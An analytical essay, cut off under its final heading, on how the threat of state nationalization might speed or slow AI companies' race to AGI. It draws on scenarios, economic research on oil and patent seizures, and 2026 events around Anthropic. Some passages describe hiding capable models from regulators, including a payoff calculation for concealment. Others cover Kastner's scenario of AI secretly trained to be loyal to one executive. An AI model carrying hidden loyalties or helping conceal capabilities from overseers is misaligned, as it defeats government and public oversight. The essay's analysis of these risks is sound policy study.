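A company that can't avoid a takeover may still want to lead the project that follows. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes how valuable this position could be. In August 2027, the White House draws up a plan in case China threatens America's lead. It would use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, the fictional American firm in the lead. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. In one of the scenario's two endings, the government does combine the leading American projects to give OpenBrain more resources.

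A plan like this makes winning more valuable and losing more costly. In the earlier example, three companies compete for a prize of $900 billion, each has an existing business worth $300 billion, and there is a 40 percent chance of a takeover that pays a quarter of the prize. If the state also takes the two losers' businesses without paying and lets the winner use them, the losers have nothing after a takeover. The winner has $1,125 billion, made up of its own $300 billion business, $225 billion in compensation and the use of $600 billion in rivals' assets. Allowing for the 60 percent chance of no takeover, the expected gap between winning and losing is $990 billion. Each company would spend $220 billion on the race, compared with $200 billion if nobody feared a takeover.

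If the state paid the losers in full for their businesses, the expected gap would shrink to $870 billion, and each company would spend about $193 billion. The United States is more likely than not to pay in full for physical property such as data centers. If the state merged all three companies on equal terms, being ahead would earn a company very little. The prospect of being chosen therefore speeds up the race only if the companies know in advance that the state will treat the leader much better than the others.

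Companies already want some of the benefits. *AI Behind Closed Doors* lists requests that AI companies have made to the US government, including 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, faster security clearances for their staff, and permission to train custom models on classified data. It adds that governments may come to treat AGI as a project of national interest and protect the companies building it, even with military resources. If one company got this help before its rivals did, it could turn a small lead into a large one.

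But the state may not choose the fastest company, so OpenBrain has to cultivate the president as well as keep its technical lead. It keeps the White House informed about its models because the executive branch is almost the only institution that could stop it. The company also hopes for less red tape, help with security, and perhaps action against its competitors. When those competitors ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, the president's support protects it.

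The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic suggests that good relations with the government can matter more than model quality when the leading models are about equally good. A company that hopes to run a national project might reasonably decide to invest in security and accommodate officials, neither of which requires reaching AGI a month earlier.

### Growing too important to seize

A company may instead hope to grow so large that the state would lose too much by taking it over. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain comes close to this in February 2027, when a White House staffer writes a memo listing options up to full nationalization. The president's advisers, who lead technology companies, object that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." The president leaves OpenBrain in private hands and adds security requirements to its military contract.

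Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, describes a more extreme version. OpenBrain's chief executive fears losing control of the company and secretly trains its AI systems to be loyal to him, and those systems pass the loyalty on to their successors. The government then orders mergers that remove his competitors, so an intervention that might have restrained him gives him more power. The scenario assumes that a company can control superintelligent AI and that nobody outside can check whom the AI obeys. Kastner regards it as one plausible story among several.

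Both stories imply a reason to hurry. If a company is most at risk of takeover when it is valuable but still weak, it should want to get through that period quickly. Hurrying works only if the company's power grows faster than the government's alarm, which is hard for the company to judge.

Economic research on nationalization suggests that the prospect of a takeover may give companies a reason not to hurry. *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Engel and Fischer, 2008) studies contracts between a government and a foreign firm in which high profits create a risk of expropriation. *Profit Sharing under the Threat of Nationalization* (Di Corato, 2010) treats the government as the holder of a call option, a right to take the project whenever it chooses. The government has more reason to use that right as the project gains value. A company that expected this would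 have more reason to share its profits with the government than to grow as fast as it could.

A government that seizes an oil field gets the oil, but if it seizes an AI company, the researchers may leave. Progress toward AGI could remove this protection against takeover. In *AI 2027*, the government's security rules force some of OpenBrain's staff out in May 2027, and the loss does little damage because AI systems already do so much of the work. A month later, most of the remaining staff can't usefully contribute. Even though such a company may be extremely powerful, a state that controlled its data centers could run it without its employees. Hurrying to automate research could therefore make a company easier to take over.

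### Taking the money early

The owners of an AI company are in a position much like that of Long's oil owner. They can release models sooner, sell more of them, pay out the profits, or sell their shares. Money already in shareholders' bank accounts is much harder for a state to seize than a data center.

Hurrying to sell products doesn't necessarily bring AGI closer, and can delay it. In Gan's baseline, a company that moved half of its research computing power to customers would reach AGI about four months later. In practice, higher sales might also pay for more chips.

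*AI 2027* describes an early release prompted by competition rather than fear of a takeover. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for the first half of 2027. In July, rivals release systems nearly as good as OpenBrain's January model and press for rules to slow the company down. OpenBrain responds by announcing AGI and selling a smaller, cheaper version of its latest model. A company that feared seizure could do the same, and might gain a large public following that would make a takeover unpopular. The release brings OpenBrain sales, but six in ten Americans disapprove of the company.

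Because fear of a takeover lowers the share price, owners who sell their shares escape the loss only if they are more worried than their buyers. A stock market listing could still change who decides how fast to race. Founders who had sold most of their shares but kept their votes would have less money at risk and might care more about control or their mission.

A company could also publish its technology so that the state could never have it exclusively. The company would lose most of the prize, since its rivals could use the technology too. Gan considers what happens if every company publishes all its capability findings at once. No company can get ahead, and each bears the full danger of its own research, so the hurdle falls from 8.3 percent to 0.25 percent. Adding a seizure risk of 1 percent a month raises it only to 1.25 percent. Widespread publication would therefore slow the race far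 more than the risk of seizure would speed it up. Gan warns that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever is published.

### Hiding progress

If the state acts when it sees a powerful model, a company might try to hide the model and still use it to speed up research. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain withholds a model called Agent-2 from the public in January 2027, partly on safety grounds, and uses it to triple the pace of its algorithmic progress. It doesn't tell the British government about the model either. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models before deployment, but it counts only external deployment.

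OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Pentagon in February, since the government might find out about the model anyway and be displeased. *AI Behind Closed Doors* likewise concludes that companies will probably do best by giving governments "targeted visibility" into their unreleased systems. A company that hides a model also gives up the revenue from selling it, and any employee who disapproves can report the secrecy. If officials find out that way, they may feel they have to take over.

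Hiding its progress would itself give a company a reason to hurry. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent a month, and discovery leads to seizure, the company faces the same pressure to finish quickly as in the earlier calculation with a monthly seizure risk of 1 percent. Rivals would also have less reason to trust the company to wait, because they couldn't see how far it had come. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

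### How the trigger changes the choice

Whether the prospect of a takeover makes a company hurry depends largely on what event triggers the takeover. In a hypothetical example, a company is so far ahead that everyone expects it to win a prize worth 100. If the state takes over, it compensates the company for half the value of whatever it takes and gives it a role worth 10.

The company has three options. It can work at its normal pace and reach AGI in 18 months. It can sprint and finish in 14.6 months, which lowers its payoff by 15 through lost sales and added danger. Or it can stop just short of AGI and sell weaker models, a business worth 70. The table shows what each option is worth, assuming that a takeover on a fixed date spares a company that already has AGI.

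| When the state takes over | Normal pace | Sprint | Stop just short | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 85 | 70 | Normal pace |
| On a fixed date, in month 12 | 60 | 45 | 45 | Normal pace |
| On a fixed date, in month 16 | 60 | 85 | 45 | Sprint |
| When a model passes a test set just below AGI | 60 | 45 | 70 | Stop just short |
| Two years after the company reaches AGI | 75 | 60 | 70 | Normal pace |

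A fixed takeover date makes the company sprint only if it can finish before that date by sprinting but not at its normal pace. In this example, that means a date between 14.6 and 18 months from now. If the state will act in month 12, the company can't finish in time even by sprinting, so it would gain nothing by trying. If the state will act in month 24, the company can finish in time at its normal pace. Real companies don't know exactly when the state will act or when they will finish, so a threat might make them hurry over a wider range of takeover dates, but each would hurry less than a company that knew sprinting would let it finish just in time.

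If a capability test triggers the takeover, a company does best by stopping below the threshold, because it keeps a business worth 70 instead of receiving 60. This holds only while its rivals stop too. If one of them goes on to AGI as part of a state project, the waiting company's business might be worth only 40, and it would have done better to go first. A capability trigger can therefore lead all the companies to stop or to rush past the threshold, depending on what each expects the others to do.

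The company might also secretly build a model that passes the capability test. Suppose this is worth 100 if the government doesn't find out and 20 if it does, while stopping is worth 70. Hiding the model is then better than stopping as long as the chance of being caught is below 37.5 percent. A government that relies on a capability test needs to be good at detecting hidden models, or the test will mainly give companies a reason to hide them.

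In the last row, the company earns 30 during its two years with AGI. The state then takes the remaining 70, pays 35 for it and provides the role worth 10, so the company receives 75 in total. Sprinting brings the finish and the takeover forward by the same amount, so the company gains nothing from sprinting. If the takeover came on a fixed date after the finish, each month saved would give the company another month of profits, but at these values finishing 3.4 months early would be worth only about 2, far less than the sprint costs.

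Aschenbrenner's forecast combines rough dates for a takeover with events that could trigger it, such as a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies. A company that took the dates literally might try to build AGI before 2027 or 2028. But if he is right about the triggers, building it sooner would only make the government act sooner, so the company would have more reason to keep out spies and avoid alarming demonstrations than to speed up.

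### Companies and governments in simulation games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some early evidence on how people behave in this situation. It reports on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides what AI research to do without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own decisions secret. The game leads toward AI powerful enough to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

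Governments often tried to take control, but usually late. Chinese companies worked so closely with their government that the two teams sometimes acted as one, and fully nationalizing the companies was fairly easy. The American government more often partnered with a company. In many of these partnerships, the company still decided whether to deploy the final system, while the government provided military protection. American companies also bargained for favorable rules or resources before they cooperated. The American team very rarely used the Defense Production Act, apparently because the companies had become so rich and influential by then.

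These bargains fit the idea that a company can become too important to seize, but the rules of the game helped produce them. When an American team tried to nationalize a company, the facilitator could require extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The Chinese team found nationalization easier. The result therefore partly reflects what the designers already believed about the two countries.

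In the games, American companies also acted behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. Some signed agreements to hold back research until the safety work was finished, then continued in secret. Companies talked to governments about safety but often neglected it themselves, particularly near the end. The facilitators offered almost every team with a finished system the chance to delay deployment over safety concerns, and no team took it.

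The game run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is weak evidence that fear of a takeover makes companies hurry. The teams were already racing one another, and no comparison group of sessions left out the threat of nationalization. A company that hid its research may have done so to surprise a rival or secretly break an agreement, rather than because it feared a takeover. The researchers also designed the game, ran the sessions and drew their conclusions from their own recollections, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most groups included people who worked in AI or were training to, but players risked only a few hours of their time, not a company as a real chief executive would.

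## What did owners do in other industries when they expected seizure?

Oil companies, forest owners and some inventors have faced the threat of seizure for decades. Economists have studied how they responded, although usually to learn about property rights rather than racing between companies.

### Drilling for oil and clearing forests

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, compared how fast countries drill for oil, pump it and clear their forests. The American Economic Review published a later version in 2000. They start with an investor who may lose everything next year. If the interest rate is r and the chance of expropriation is π, a dollar due in a year is worth this much today:

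**(1 − π) / (1 + r)**

With an interest rate of 4 percent and a 10 percent chance of expropriation within the year, a dollar due next year is worth about 87 cents today, compared with 96 cents for a safe owner. If a forest owner can sell some timber for $100 now or $106 next year, a safe owner waits, because $106 next year is worth about $102 today. A threatened owner cuts the trees now, because the later sale is worth only about $92.

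An oil company that fears seizure may instead drill less. Suppose a well costs $100 to drill and pays $150 after five years. A company safe from seizure values that payment at $123 today and drills, but a threatened company values it at $73 and doesn't. Fear of seizure can therefore lead owners to clear forests but leave oil in the ground. It should slow work that needs heavy upfront spending and speed up the sale of existing assets.

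Bohn and Deacon built an index of how secure ownership was in each country, because they had no direct measure of what owners feared. They based it on the country's type of government and its record of revolutions, assassinations and other upheavals, and weighted each factor by how strongly it correlated with investment across the whole economy. The table shows how much more activity there was in countries where the index was one standard deviation (a typical gap between countries) higher.

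| Activity | Observations | Difference with more secure ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | 3,225 country-years | 4.3 percentage points more of national output |
| Oil wells drilled | 643 country-years | 46 percent more |
| Oil output relative to known reserves | 687 country-years | 25 percent more |
| Change in forest area, 1980 to 1985 | 71 countries | 2.3 percentage points more growth, or less loss |

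The results for drilling and forests fit the pattern. At least on average, the result for oil output contradicts Long's prediction that threatened owners pump faster. Bohn and Deacon's explanation is that pumping also takes a lot of equipment, which threatened owners don't buy.

These are mostly differences between countries, and secure countries differ from insecure ones in many other ways. When Bohn and Deacon allowed for lasting differences between countries, the index no longer had a statistically significant link with either drilling or output. They also tested 25 countries separately and found a significant link between the index and output in seven. Output rose with security in West Germany, Mexico, Peru and Turkey. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, it rose when ownership became less secure, as Long would have expected.

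Bohn and Deacon also examined the parts of the index separately. Oil output was higher under democratic governments, but it was also higher in countries with frequent assassinations and guerrilla warfare. They suggest that the type of government indicates how safe the equipment is, while upheaval indicates how safe the oil is. Companies don't install equipment they fear losing, but once it is installed, they pump faster if they fear losing the oil. Bohn and Deacon accept that other explanations are possible.

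### Venezuela's oil companies before nationalization

Oil companies in Venezuela knew roughly when they would lose their property, because many of their concessions were due to return to the state in the early 1980s. A law of July 1971 made the terms much harsher. According to the CIA's *Venezuela* (1972), an intelligence memo on foreign investment, the law extended the handover to pipelines, refineries and office buildings outside the concession areas. It also let the government regulate drilling and exploration, and cancel the concessions of companies that didn't comply.

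The companies had been running down their investments for years by then. After the fall of the dictatorship in 1958, the new government raised taxes and stopped granting concessions. From 1962 to 1967, American oil companies spent less on new equipment than their old equipment lost in value, and the book value of their holdings fell from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion. American investment in the rest of the economy grew by almost 20 percent over the same years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the government was also protecting other industries from imports.

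The 1971 law was meant to stop owners from letting their equipment decay before the handover. Each year, they had to deposit 10 percent of their depreciation allowances in a fund that would pay for repairs when the concessions ended. The companies estimated that this could cost them up to $45 million a year, or about 11 percent of their 1970 earnings.

Oil companies in Venezuela did not rush to pump oil while they still owned it. Venezuelan output fell by 4 percent in 1971, while world output rose by 5.3 percent. In December, President Rafael Caldera ordered the companies to keep their exports near their record 1970 level. A company that fell more than 10 percent short could lose half or more of its net earnings. Caldera would have had little need for this rule if the companies had been hurrying to sell.

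But the approaching handover was only one reason for the decline. Producing a barrel cost about 51 cents in Venezuela, compared with 12 cents in the Persian Gulf, and a fall in shipping rates had made distant oil cheaper for American buyers. Higher taxes had also raised the government's share of gross oil profits from 71 percent in 1969 to an estimated 85 percent in 1971. An owner who must hand over most of today's profit has much less reason to hurry production than the owner in Long's model.

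The 1971 law did not end all investment either. Between July and September, Shell, Occidental and Mobil signed contracts to develop new fields at a cost of about $200 million. Caldera had privately promised to apply the law reasonably, and the CIA reported that most foreign companies kept their confidence until the December decrees. Most oil companies then cut back their investment plans. They had already known about the handover, so they apparently changed their plans because of how the government was treating them in the meantime.

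The official date also turned out to be wrong, as Venezuela nationalized its oil in August 1975, years before most of the concessions were due to end. Caracas Chronicles' *How the Oil Debate Changed Venezuela After August 29, 1975* (2018) describes a commission that was given six months to study the return of the concessions and produced a draft law giving the state full control of the industry. In February 1972, the CIA had thought the huge cost of immediate nationalization should persuade politicians to settle for token moves. Oil prices roughly quadrupled between that forecast and the nationalization, which made the industry far more attractive to own.

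### Contracts that make seizure less tempting

An oil company can make seizure less tempting by giving the government more when prices are high. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, studied 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries. In their theory, summarized in VoxEU's *Oil price risk expropriation and bilateral investment treaties*, a government that can't credibly promise to honor a contract should receive payments that rise and fall with the oil price. The government also has to consider that a seizure would lead to lawsuits and the loss of foreign investment and expertise.

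Stroebel and van Benthem found that even the best possible contract leaves some risk of seizure if the company doesn't know how much a seizure would cost the government. Suppose an oil field earns 100, and there is a 90 percent chance that seizing it would cost the government 40 and a 10 percent chance that it would cost only 20. If the company pays the government 60, it prevents a seizure in the first case but not the second. It then has a 90 percent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 36 on average. To rule out seizure, it would have to pay 80 and keep only 20, so it does better on average by accepting a 10 percent chance of losing everything.

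In practice, the payments in oil contracts rise almost linearly with the oil price, and Stroebel and van Benthem think this helps to explain why governments seize oil fields. A government that receives half the profit gains 30 by seizing a field that earns 60, but 100 by seizing one that earns 200. If a seizure costs it 40, it seizes only the second field. An AI company that reached AGI would resemble an oil field after the oil price had suddenly multiplied. OpenAI's reported offer to donate 5 percent of its shares might earn goodwill now, but it would do little to reduce the government's incentive to seize the company later, since the government could still gain the other 95 percent.

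Oil companies have also changed when activity and payments happen under their contracts. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) describes research on oil data going back to 1960. At first, governments rarely dared to seize oil fields because the companies' home countries might respond with military force. Once that threat faded, seizures became more common and companies began to "backload" their contracts, leaving more of the activity and payments for later years. A government that seized a field early would then risk losing the later activity and payments.

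This is some of the best evidence on an expected threat, because companies changed their contracts when seizure became possible, not only after it had happened to them. It is also evidence against the idea that owners hurry when they expect seizure. The companies protected themselves by giving the government a reason to wait, rather than by trying to take their profits early.

### German patents seized by surprise

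Studies of invention are closer to AI research, but most of them concern seizures that owners didn't expect. In November 1918, a week before the armistice, Congress amended a wartime law to confiscate all enemy-owned U.S. patents. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed many of the German chemical patents to American firms. The Germans had made these inventions years earlier, so fear of seizure probably had little effect on that work. Economists can only study what inventors did afterward.

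Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used 128,953 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 to compare narrow fields in which American firms received licenses with fields in which they didn't. They found that licensing raised American invention by about 20 percent, but the full effect took eight or nine years to appear. Patents often leave out information a chemist needs. The German company BASF had withheld critical information about its Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce it.

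*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015), a working paper that became a journal article in 2017, examined 79,591 chemical patents that inventors had applied for in Germany between 1900 and 1930. After 1918, German inventors applied for about 28 percent more patents in the fields where German owners had lost patents to compulsory licensing, allowing for the trend in other fields. Some of these may have been low-value patents meant to obstruct rivals, but the increase was still 17 percent for patents that owners thought worth renewing for at least five years.

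The 50 German firms whose own patents had been licensed reacted most strongly. Their patenting in the affected fields rose by 91 percent relative to other firms. The increase was 35 percent when measured only through 1924, before the largest companies combined into IG Farben and divided up their research.

Baten and colleagues think competition drove the increase. American firms could use the German inventions, and more German firms entered the same fields, so the leading firms had to invent more to stay ahead. The effect was strongest in fields that a few firms had dominated. The owners could also keep inventing because they had lost only their American patents and still had their patents, factories and chemists in Germany.

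The owners also had little reason to expect another seizure. Baten and colleagues say people at the time saw the confiscation as a "one-shot event", and warn that firms may invest less if they expect repeated confiscations. Their study therefore shows that inventors can recover from a surprise seizure, but not how they would behave under a continuing threat.

### Secrecy orders that inventors could expect again

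In July 1940, Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret if publication might harm national defense. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 such orders from the Second World War. An inventor under an order kept the invention but couldn't disclose it and received no patent. Inventors couldn't appeal, and breaking an order could lead to two years in prison. They could offer their inventions to the government and ask for payment if they eventually received a patent.

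The orders were concentrated in fields with military uses. Of the applications from 1939 to 1945 that later became patents, secrecy orders had covered 45 percent in cryptography and 38 percent in radar. The first order must have surprised many firms, since some didn't know that the Patent Office had this power. After that, they knew which of their fields were at risk. The government lifted most of the orders in November 1945 but kept the power to issue new ones, and in 1951 Congress passed a law to continue the system in peacetime.

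Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war by the share of their wartime applications that had been secret. Among firms without government research contracts, those whose applications in a field had all been secret were about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field again from 1946 to 1950 than those with almost none secret. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s.

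Firms that did research for the government showed no significant decline. These contractors may have kept working in these fields because the government paid for the research, whether or not they could sell the results. They differed from other firms in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that a valuable role (R) can make up for losing the commercial prize.

Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks a fall in research is more likely, because small firms reacted most strongly and large firms would have found it easier to switch from patents to trade secrets. Secrecy also kept some inventions from the market. When Gross searched DuPont's catalogs for technical terms from new patents, almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949, they were about as common as terms from the other patents.

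The orders don't seem to have stopped progress in the affected fields as a whole. Patenting in the fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross had no good comparison group for entire fields, so the orders may still have slowed their growth. But individual firms can leave a field without slowing it much if the government and its contractors keep working on it.

### How well do these cases fit AI?

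AI companies pay for data centers, researchers and training long before they earn anything from a frontier model, just as oil companies pay for drilling long before they sell any oil. Bohn and Deacon's drilling result and the decline in Venezuelan oil investment are therefore reasons to expect that fear of a takeover would reduce spending on future models. But the size of the effect in oil can't be applied to AI, because an oil company that distrusts one government can drill in another country, while American AI companies probably can't leave the United States.

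Equipment that a company has already paid for may have the opposite effect. Bohn and Deacon expect a higher risk of seizure to speed up oil production in the short run and slow it in the long run, as owners stop replacing their equipment. An AI company might similarly cancel a data center planned for 2029 and use its current chips as hard as it could. The threat of seizure should therefore delay AGI if it needs several more generations of data centers, but could bring it closer if the current ones are almost enough.

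A company could also use its chips intensively to sell more access to its existing models, rather than to do more research. This is the closest match to clearing a forest, except that the company still has its models afterward. A company usually has little reason to delay selling a finished model even when it feels safe from seizure, so fear of seizure would mostly affect models it is holding back and prices it is keeping low to attract customers.

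More sales also require more computing power, which the company may have to take from research. Suppose it can use a set of chips either to earn $11 billion now by serving customers or to train a model that will bring in $15 billion in two years. Ignoring interest, a company with no risk of seizure does better to train the model. If the risk that the state takes everything (μ) is 2 percent a month, the expected value of the $15 billion falls to about $9.2 billion, and the company does better to serve customers. Serving customers becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 1.3 percent a month.

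The extension of Gan's model in the previous section gave the opposite result because its companies have nothing to sell before the race ends and are safe from seizure afterward. A real company's response depends on whether selling products or finishing the race looks more likely to protect its money.

The comparison with oil is weakest on competition. A company that postpones a well can usually drill it later, but an AI company that postpones a training run may lose the whole prize to a rival. Fear of seizure may therefore reduce AI research less than it reduces drilling. The German chemical firms' reaction to new competitors suggests that rivalry can outweigh the loss of some property. But those firms were competing for a long series of inventions and could recover from losing a few, while a company that lost AGI to the state might have nothing comparable left to invent.

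Some oil companies compete for the same oil. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* models firms that share one supply and don't know which of them the state will exclude. It offers a theoretical explanation for the mixed evidence on extraction. Each firm has a reason to take more now in case it loses access, but also a reason to leave some, because it may later share the supply with fewer rivals. The firms divide the oil rather than compete for a single prize, so the model is still not a close match for a race to AGI.

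The wartime secrecy orders are the closest match to the directive that barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June 2026. In both cases, the government cited national security, and the owner kept its property but lost much of the freedom to use it. Gross's results suggest that repeated orders would drive some companies out of frontier AI, especially those without government work. Firms in the data that had worked in only one field were particularly likely to stop patenting altogether, which is a worse sign for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Google.

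The state would also gain more quickly from seizing an AI model than it did from seizing German patents. BASF could keep important knowledge out of its patent applications, but a government with a model's weights and enough chips could run the model immediately. An AI company could still protect some of its research methods by not writing them down, but this would make it harder for its staff to work together.

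Many of the measured effects took years to appear, and AGI may arrive sooner. American chemists needed most of a decade to benefit from the German patents, and Gross measured patenting in five-year periods. If AGI is two or three years away, gradual changes in where companies invest may come too late to affect the race. But investment plans can change faster, as in Venezuela, where oil companies were cutting theirs by February 1972, two months after Caldera's decrees.

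## How have AI companies and investors behaved as the threat became real?

If the prospect of a takeover slows the race, investors should pay less for shares in frontier companies, and the companies should commit less money to computing power and release their strongest models more slowly. If it speeds up the race, companies should sell shares to the public earlier, release models faster and seek closer ties to the government. The threat became much more concrete in 2026 with the Pentagon's February ultimatum to Anthropic and the June directive that restricted two of the company's models. The actions of companies and investors around those dates are a rough test of both predictions.

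The behavior of AI companies and investors fits the first prediction poorly. Some of it fits the second, but nearly every apparent sign of hurry also has an ordinary commercial explanation.

### What executives have said

In the spring of 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Alex Karp talked publicly about the possibility of nationalization. Karp expected it, and Altman thought it unlikely. Lawyers for the biggest AI companies were following the question too.

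Remarks like these reveal little about how hard a company is racing. Karp's company, Palantir, doesn't build frontier models and already has large military contracts, so a state-run AGI project might be a good customer for it. OpenAI has offered the public some of its shares, which suggests that it takes the politics of ownership seriously even if Altman doubts that a takeover will happen.

Musk's business decisions don't fit easily with an all-out race to AGI. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of Anthropic's finances from public records, describes a reported contract under which Anthropic rents computing power from Musk's xAI for $1.25 billion a month. The contract came to light in a filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. A company that cared only about reaching AGI first would be unlikely to rent chips to one of its closest rivals. An owner who feared seizure might prefer to collect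 the rent now, just as an oil owner might sell oil now because the state may take the field later. But xAI may just have had more chips than it could use.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, shows that the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

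Accounts of the filing differ on whether those risks include a takeover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, put "possible nationalization" in a heading about the company's political risks. Two weeks later, Porcaro wrote that the filing "may be missing" the risk of the government seizing control of the company. The two accounts may be compatible, because Porcaro was mainly concerned with a cheap seizure of the special shares that carry control, and a general warning about nationalization wouldn't alert investors to that.

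Reporters most often quoted the warnings about milder measures. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its political positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." It said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. It also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the White House's framework for examining models before release, and the possible return of export controls. Those controls could again give the government the final say over who uses Anthropic's best models, so the filing covers at least one form of takeover, even though the company would keep its shares.

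Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" no matter how the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. An earlier article, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), noted that companies routinely warn investors about changes in policy, particularly if they work for the government.

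A risk list is mostly legal protection. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a danger it knew about, while listing one more has almost no downside. Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Readers therefore can't tell from a mention of nationalization how likely the company thinks it is, or whether anyone there has changed a research schedule because of it.

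Anthropic's plans are more informative. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concluded that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. In June, days after submitting a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic similarly suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if developers in other countries agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

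Anthropic says it is moving fast because of its rivals. Mills reported that the company even told investors its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic's explanation for its speed is the usual one in a race, and it doesn't involve a government takeover. But a company hurrying to finish before the government acted would have good reason to leave that motive out of a public document that officials would read.

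### The price of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic sold its first public shares on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. The base offering of 980 million shares raised about $81 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock market debut. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the stock rose 17 percent that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

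| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| May | Last private funding round | $965 billion |
| Early September | Bets on the first trading day | About a 60 percent chance of $2 trillion or more |
| Early November | Target for the listing | $1.4 trillion |
| November 19 | Offer price of $83 | About $1.5 trillion |
| November 19 | Close of trading | About $1.75 trillion |
| December 4 | Shares about 45 percent above the offer price | About $2.2 trillion |

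Investors were willing to fund a company that the government had blacklisted in March and restricted in June, though they might have paid more without the threat of a takeover. In the earlier example, with a 40 percent chance of takeover and courts awarding 80 percent of the last share price, fear lowers the price by about 12 percent. On those numbers, the $83 shares would have sold for about $94 without the fear, and Anthropic would have raised about $92 billion instead of $81 billion. The fear would therefore have reduced the amount raised by about one-eighth, leaving Anthropic with most of the money.

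Anthropic wasn't short of money anyway. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. A higher cost of capital slows a company when it has to choose between projects, but in late 2026 Anthropic could apparently afford everything it wanted to do that year.

SpaceX also raised $75 billion in its June listing, according to Newcomer and Dotan (2026), whose newsletter appeared on June 12, the day of the directive. Those investors had therefore decided to buy before they knew that the government could shut off a leading model overnight. They were also buying a rocket and satellite business, so the sale is weak evidence of what they thought about AGI.

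### Market reactions to the June restrictions

The June 12 directive would have been the best single test of investors' opinions if Anthropic's shares had been trading. Some commentators expected a large effect. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability*, argued the next day that breakthroughs may be worth less than investors assume if passing a certain level of capability brings government restrictions. This is the simplest argument that the threat dampens racing, and it applies most to the strongest models.

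At its May revenue rate of $47 billion a year, Anthropic would have lost about $2.3 billion if it had earned nothing during the 18 days of restrictions. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of its $965 billion valuation, and it lost less because its other models stayed on sale. A larger fall in a share price would have revealed new expectations among investors, such as more government orders or customers moving to other suppliers.

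The closest thing to a market price comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. In early September, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), bettors there gave Anthropic about a 60 percent chance of being worth at least $2 trillion, twice its value in May, on its first trading day. By then, good news had more than offset any damage the June directive had done to expectations.

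The bettors were too optimistic. They had also put the chance of a listing by October 31 at 88.5 percent, and Anthropic missed that date by almost three weeks. Fear of the government may have contributed to the lower valuation, but so may Anthropic's results. Revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's expected value by about 4 percent.

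It is equally hard to measure how talk of state shareholdings affected share prices, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when Trump took an interest in public stakes in early June. In an earlier case, Intel's shares climbed in the summer of 2025 after the federal government invested in it. Nvidia then bought a $5 billion stake, so the government's investment doesn't explain all of the rise. But investors evidently didn't treat a passive government stake as the first step toward confiscation.

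### Computing power promised years ahead

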